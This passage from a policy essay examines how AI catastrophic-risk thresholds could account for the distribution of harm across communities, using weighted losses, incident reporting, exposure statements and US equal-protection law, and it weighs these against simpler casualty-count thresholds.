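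Experts seem wary of making such estimates decisive. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), but a strict rule against releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.

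### Weighting losses and adding incidents together

Case B would meet a threshold based on weighted losses. Because the draft caps the factor at 5, an incident must still cause at least $200 million of actual damage, which excludes ordinary thefts and frauds. Regulators would need victims' incomes, though a regional average would usually be good enough. Developers could exploit the rule through their choice of region. If the victims lived in a poor part of a country with an average income of $40,000, a developer that used the national average would get a factor of 1.25, and the $600 million loss would count as only $750 million.

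This design could affect release decisions in cybersecurity, because AI can make it profitable to attack poorer people. Suppose stealing $30 from someone takes $50 worth of a skilled hacker's time, so the hacker doesn't bother. If a model cuts the cost to $1, the theft becomes profitable and can be repeated millions of times. The Berkeley threshold for previously unaffected targets would cover this change. A company that measures harm only in unweighted dollars might not test for it, because each target has so little to steal.

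A running total would count Case C's 200 deaths together only if regulators pooled incident reports and showed that the incidents had a common cause. Developers could exploit the common-cause requirement by updating their models often and arguing that each version had a different fault.

The more serious problem is that a running total depends mainly on how many people use a model. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in October 2025, would exceed 50 deaths in a year if it contributed to one death for every 15 million users. A much more dangerous chatbot with a million users might never reach 50. The total also doesn't reflect who the victims are, so 200 deaths in one minority count the same as 200 spread across all patients.

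Developers could estimate a running total before release for products with measurable faults. As Raman and colleagues describe, the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices by combining the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. In Case C, suppose the software gives the wrong dose to 1 in 100 of the 100,000 minority patients, and a fifth of those patients die:

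100,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 200 deaths.

If the hospitals also treat 1.9 million other patients without errors, the overall malfunction rate is only 1 in 2,000, which a tester might find acceptable. The tester would see the danger to the minority only by calculating the rate separately for each group.

### Naming the kind of harm

A rights test would include Case C without anyone having to choose a number. It could also change a release decision when the harm shows up in a model's behaviour, as with illegal images. But many breaches of rights don't show up there, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that thresholds based on capabilities suit these risks badly because a test of the model alone may not reveal them. For example, whether a hiring tool discriminates can depend on the employer's data and on how managers use its scores.

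Without a numerical threshold, a developer can use the vagueness to conclude that its own model poses no grave risk to rights, and a zealous regulator could treat every biased output as a catastrophe. A measure of disparity might help. Raman and colleagues suggest that auditors compare outcomes between groups, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicating little disparity. American employment regulators have used a similar "four-fifths" rule of thumb since 1978.

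But the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor compares. In Case D, if the country has 1 million people, 5% of the small group die, compared with about 0.11% of everyone else. The ratio of death rates is 46, but the ratio of survival rates is 95% to 99.89%, or 0.95, which is well within the acceptable range. For rare disasters, a rule would have to specify that auditors compare rates of harm. It would again need a minimum number of victims, because two deaths in one group and one in another can already give a ratio of 2.

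### Changing what companies report

A one-victim report wouldn't change the definition of catastrophe. Unlike the incident rules in California and New York, it doesn't require a loss of control over the model or its weights, so it would cover dosing errors and suicides after conversations with chatbots. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and the databases don't work well together.

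The obvious false alarms are deaths that would have happened anyway. Suppose 2% of the minority patients in Case C normally die in hospital. Each of the 40 hospitals would expect about 50 deaths a year among its 2,500 minority patients, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 7 in either direction, so five extra deaths would not stand out. Across all 40 hospitals, the expected total is 2,000 and chance typically moves it by about 45, so 200 extra deaths would be very hard to miss. Reports therefore help most when an agency pools them and records which group the patients belonged to. Under a duty to report only deaths already traced to a model, the agency would miss the pattern, and a developer could benefit from not investigating.

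Reports come too late to stop a model's first release, but they could still lead a company to withdraw the model or to test the next one for the same fault.

An exposure statement would make developers think about victims earlier. Ziosi and colleagues describe existing standards with similar provisions. Under one from the engineering body IEEE, developers should identify everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. For self-driving cars, the standard's list includes pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates. Ziosi and colleagues add that organisations have few good methods for turning such lists into decisions.

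Current threat models don't necessarily include this information. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether several AI systems interact to cause it. The dimension closest to distribution is "reach", which separates harm to people involved in an activity from harm to outsiders. Chin puts chemical and biological attacks in the first category, so even this dimension would not draw attention to bystanders in a small settlement.

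Developers could gather the information for an exposure statement fairly easily, using public data on hospitals, incomes and infrastructure. The most likely abuse is a stock sentence saying that vulnerable groups may face greater risks. Legislators could make that harder by requiring developers to name the exposed places, explain why they are exposed and report any difference in how well the safeguards protect them. Developers should probably send the most sensitive details to the state in confidence, because a published list of the least protected towns would also help attackers.

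An exposure statement doesn't classify anything, so it creates no false alarms in the legal sense, but it could still change a release. If a company stated that rural clinics with old software were the most likely victims, it would struggle to justify testing the model only against well-defended corporate networks.

### Could a US law name racial or ethnic groups?

A law that gave extra weight to deaths in named racial groups would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply the same principle to the federal government through the Fifth. A law that treats people differently by race, even to help a disadvantaged group, must pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The Supreme Court confirmed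 that this test applies to federal programmes in *Adarand v. Peña* (1995) and used it in 2023 to end race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

A state could reply that the law imposes duties on developers without regard to their race, but this argument is uncertain because the law would still distribute protection by race. The state could also argue that saving lives is as compelling an interest as any. A court might agree but still find that the law is not narrowly tailored, since the state could protect the same people by lowering the casualty figure for everybody.

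Courts have avoided a similar question in health care. In December 2021, New York's health department told doctors to treat being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when COVID-19 drugs were scarce. Two residents sued, but federal courts dismissed the case because neither had shown that the guidance injured him. A developer facing a fine under an AI law could more easily show an injury.

Legislators could instead refer to disproportionate harm to any racial group, without naming one. This is legally safer, but courts might still apply strict scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. California* (2005) to a prison policy that segregated inmates of all races alike. A law that only requires companies to record victims' race should be safer still, because governments routinely collect such data and recording it does not by itself give anybody more protection.

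Neutral wording by place or income would avoid most of the problem. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral law that affects racial groups differently faces strict scrutiny only if a challenger shows that legislators intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that poverty does not trigger strict scrutiny, so the weighted loss should be fairly safe. Legislators who said they chose income as a substitute for race would invite a challenge, though they would not necessarily lose it. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld neutral admissions rules at a Virginia high school that officials had adopted partly to improve racial diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

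Native American tribes are a partial exception. Since *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court has treated membership of a federally recognised tribe as political rather than racial for many purposes. A community share that covered tribal lands would therefore be easier to defend than one based on ethnicity. Tribes are also among the communities that a disaster like Case A could threaten most.

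Neutral rules based on place or income would not single out the victims in Case C, who belong to one minority but live in many places and may have ordinary incomes. Recording race in incident reports would help regulators notice the pattern without making race a trigger. The federal government might resist even that, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to move away from legal claims based on unequal effects alone.

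### Who should choose the numbers?

The experts in the threshold survey strongly opposed leaving the choice to AI companies alone (average rating −1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

They wanted input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66). This is encouraging for anyone worried about distribution, but a panel cannot consult the most affected people until someone has identified them. In Case A, the residents may not know that an attacker would choose their settlement. An exposure statement would at least help a panel begin to identify who is most affected.

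Some survey participants doubted that the public, or even affected people, had the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a reasonable concern when estimating the probability of a cyberattack, but it is less relevant to deciding whether losing 45 of 60 residents is worse than 45 scattered deaths, which is a moral question on which engineers have no special authority. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that risk analysis had to take account of public attitudes and values. The paper argues that AI developers have been able to set their own speculative thresholds because society has never agreed on how much AI risk it will tolerate.

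MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the survey of 272 experts described earlier, reports that general-purpose AI developers and governing bodies bear most of the responsibility for addressing the risks but are not the most vulnerable to them. This mismatch may explain why the companies' incentives are poor. Other industries have the same mismatch and handle it with enforced standards and liability. In American aviation, for instance, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

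Surveys in Australia and the United States show public caution about AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. 80% supported a 10-year delay in advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards.

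These answers support stricter limits on the total risk, but they don't show how people would divide that risk between groups. A person who wants AI to be as safe as flying might or might not accept a higher risk for one region in exchange for a lower national total. None of the 98 statements in the expert survey was about how harm is distributed between groups either. The closest statement was that different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, should have different risk thresholds. Experts supported it, with an average response of 1.22.

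Governments can set limits before everyone agrees on them. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommends using expert consensus to set interim limits where data are scarce, as regulators have done in radiology and food safety. If those limits cover distribution, though, the expert panel would need to publish the value judgements behind its figures, because agreement among experts would not turn those judgements into technical findings.

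### The case for keeping thresholds simple

The best argument against this extra detail is that it would rarely change what companies do to prevent a catastrophe. If a company already tests whether a model can help make nerve agents, adding a community share doesn't protect villagers any further. It also gives the company's lawyers, whose attention is limited, another clause to interpret. A safety team that spends a month estimating harm to each group has a month less to look for ways around the safeguards, and missing one could kill people in every group.

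A simple number also makes it easier for people to know their duties. An employee who thinks a model could help kill 60 people can see that the risk is above California's casualty figure without knowing who the victims would be. If the threshold were a share of a community, the same employee might need census data and have to judge where the settlement ends. The Frontier Model Forum argues that decisions about safety become more ad hoc without thresholds fixed in advance. Companies under commercial pressure may then find reasons to release a model. Respondents to the threshold survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), and each new judgement about groups makes verification harder.

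Outsiders can also use a simple number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June, asked forecasters how likely an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people is. It reports that experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050. Forecasters could not give a comparable answer about a "substantial disparity", because they would not know what counts as one.

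Governments can also agree more easily on a simple threshold. Experts in the threshold survey wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). New York and California could share a definition because it was short and named no groups. Governments disagree about which minorities exist, and some persecute the groups that a distributional rule would be meant to help. A threshold of fifty deaths avoids these disputes because it has the same meaning in every country. A court challenge to a racial trigger could also delay the rest of the law, putting existing protections at risk.

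These arguments are strong against a complicated trigger, especially one that lets the state block a model. They are weaker against the weighted loss, because a company that counts only unweighted dollars may never test for attacks on poor regions. They hardly apply to recording who was harmed, since a developer can follow a simple threshold and still add that information to an incident report.

Simple thresholds also need revision when they turn out to miss something important. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to adapt them, including replacing the measure if necessary. Legislators can revise a threshold to account for distribution only if somebody has kept a record of who was harmed.
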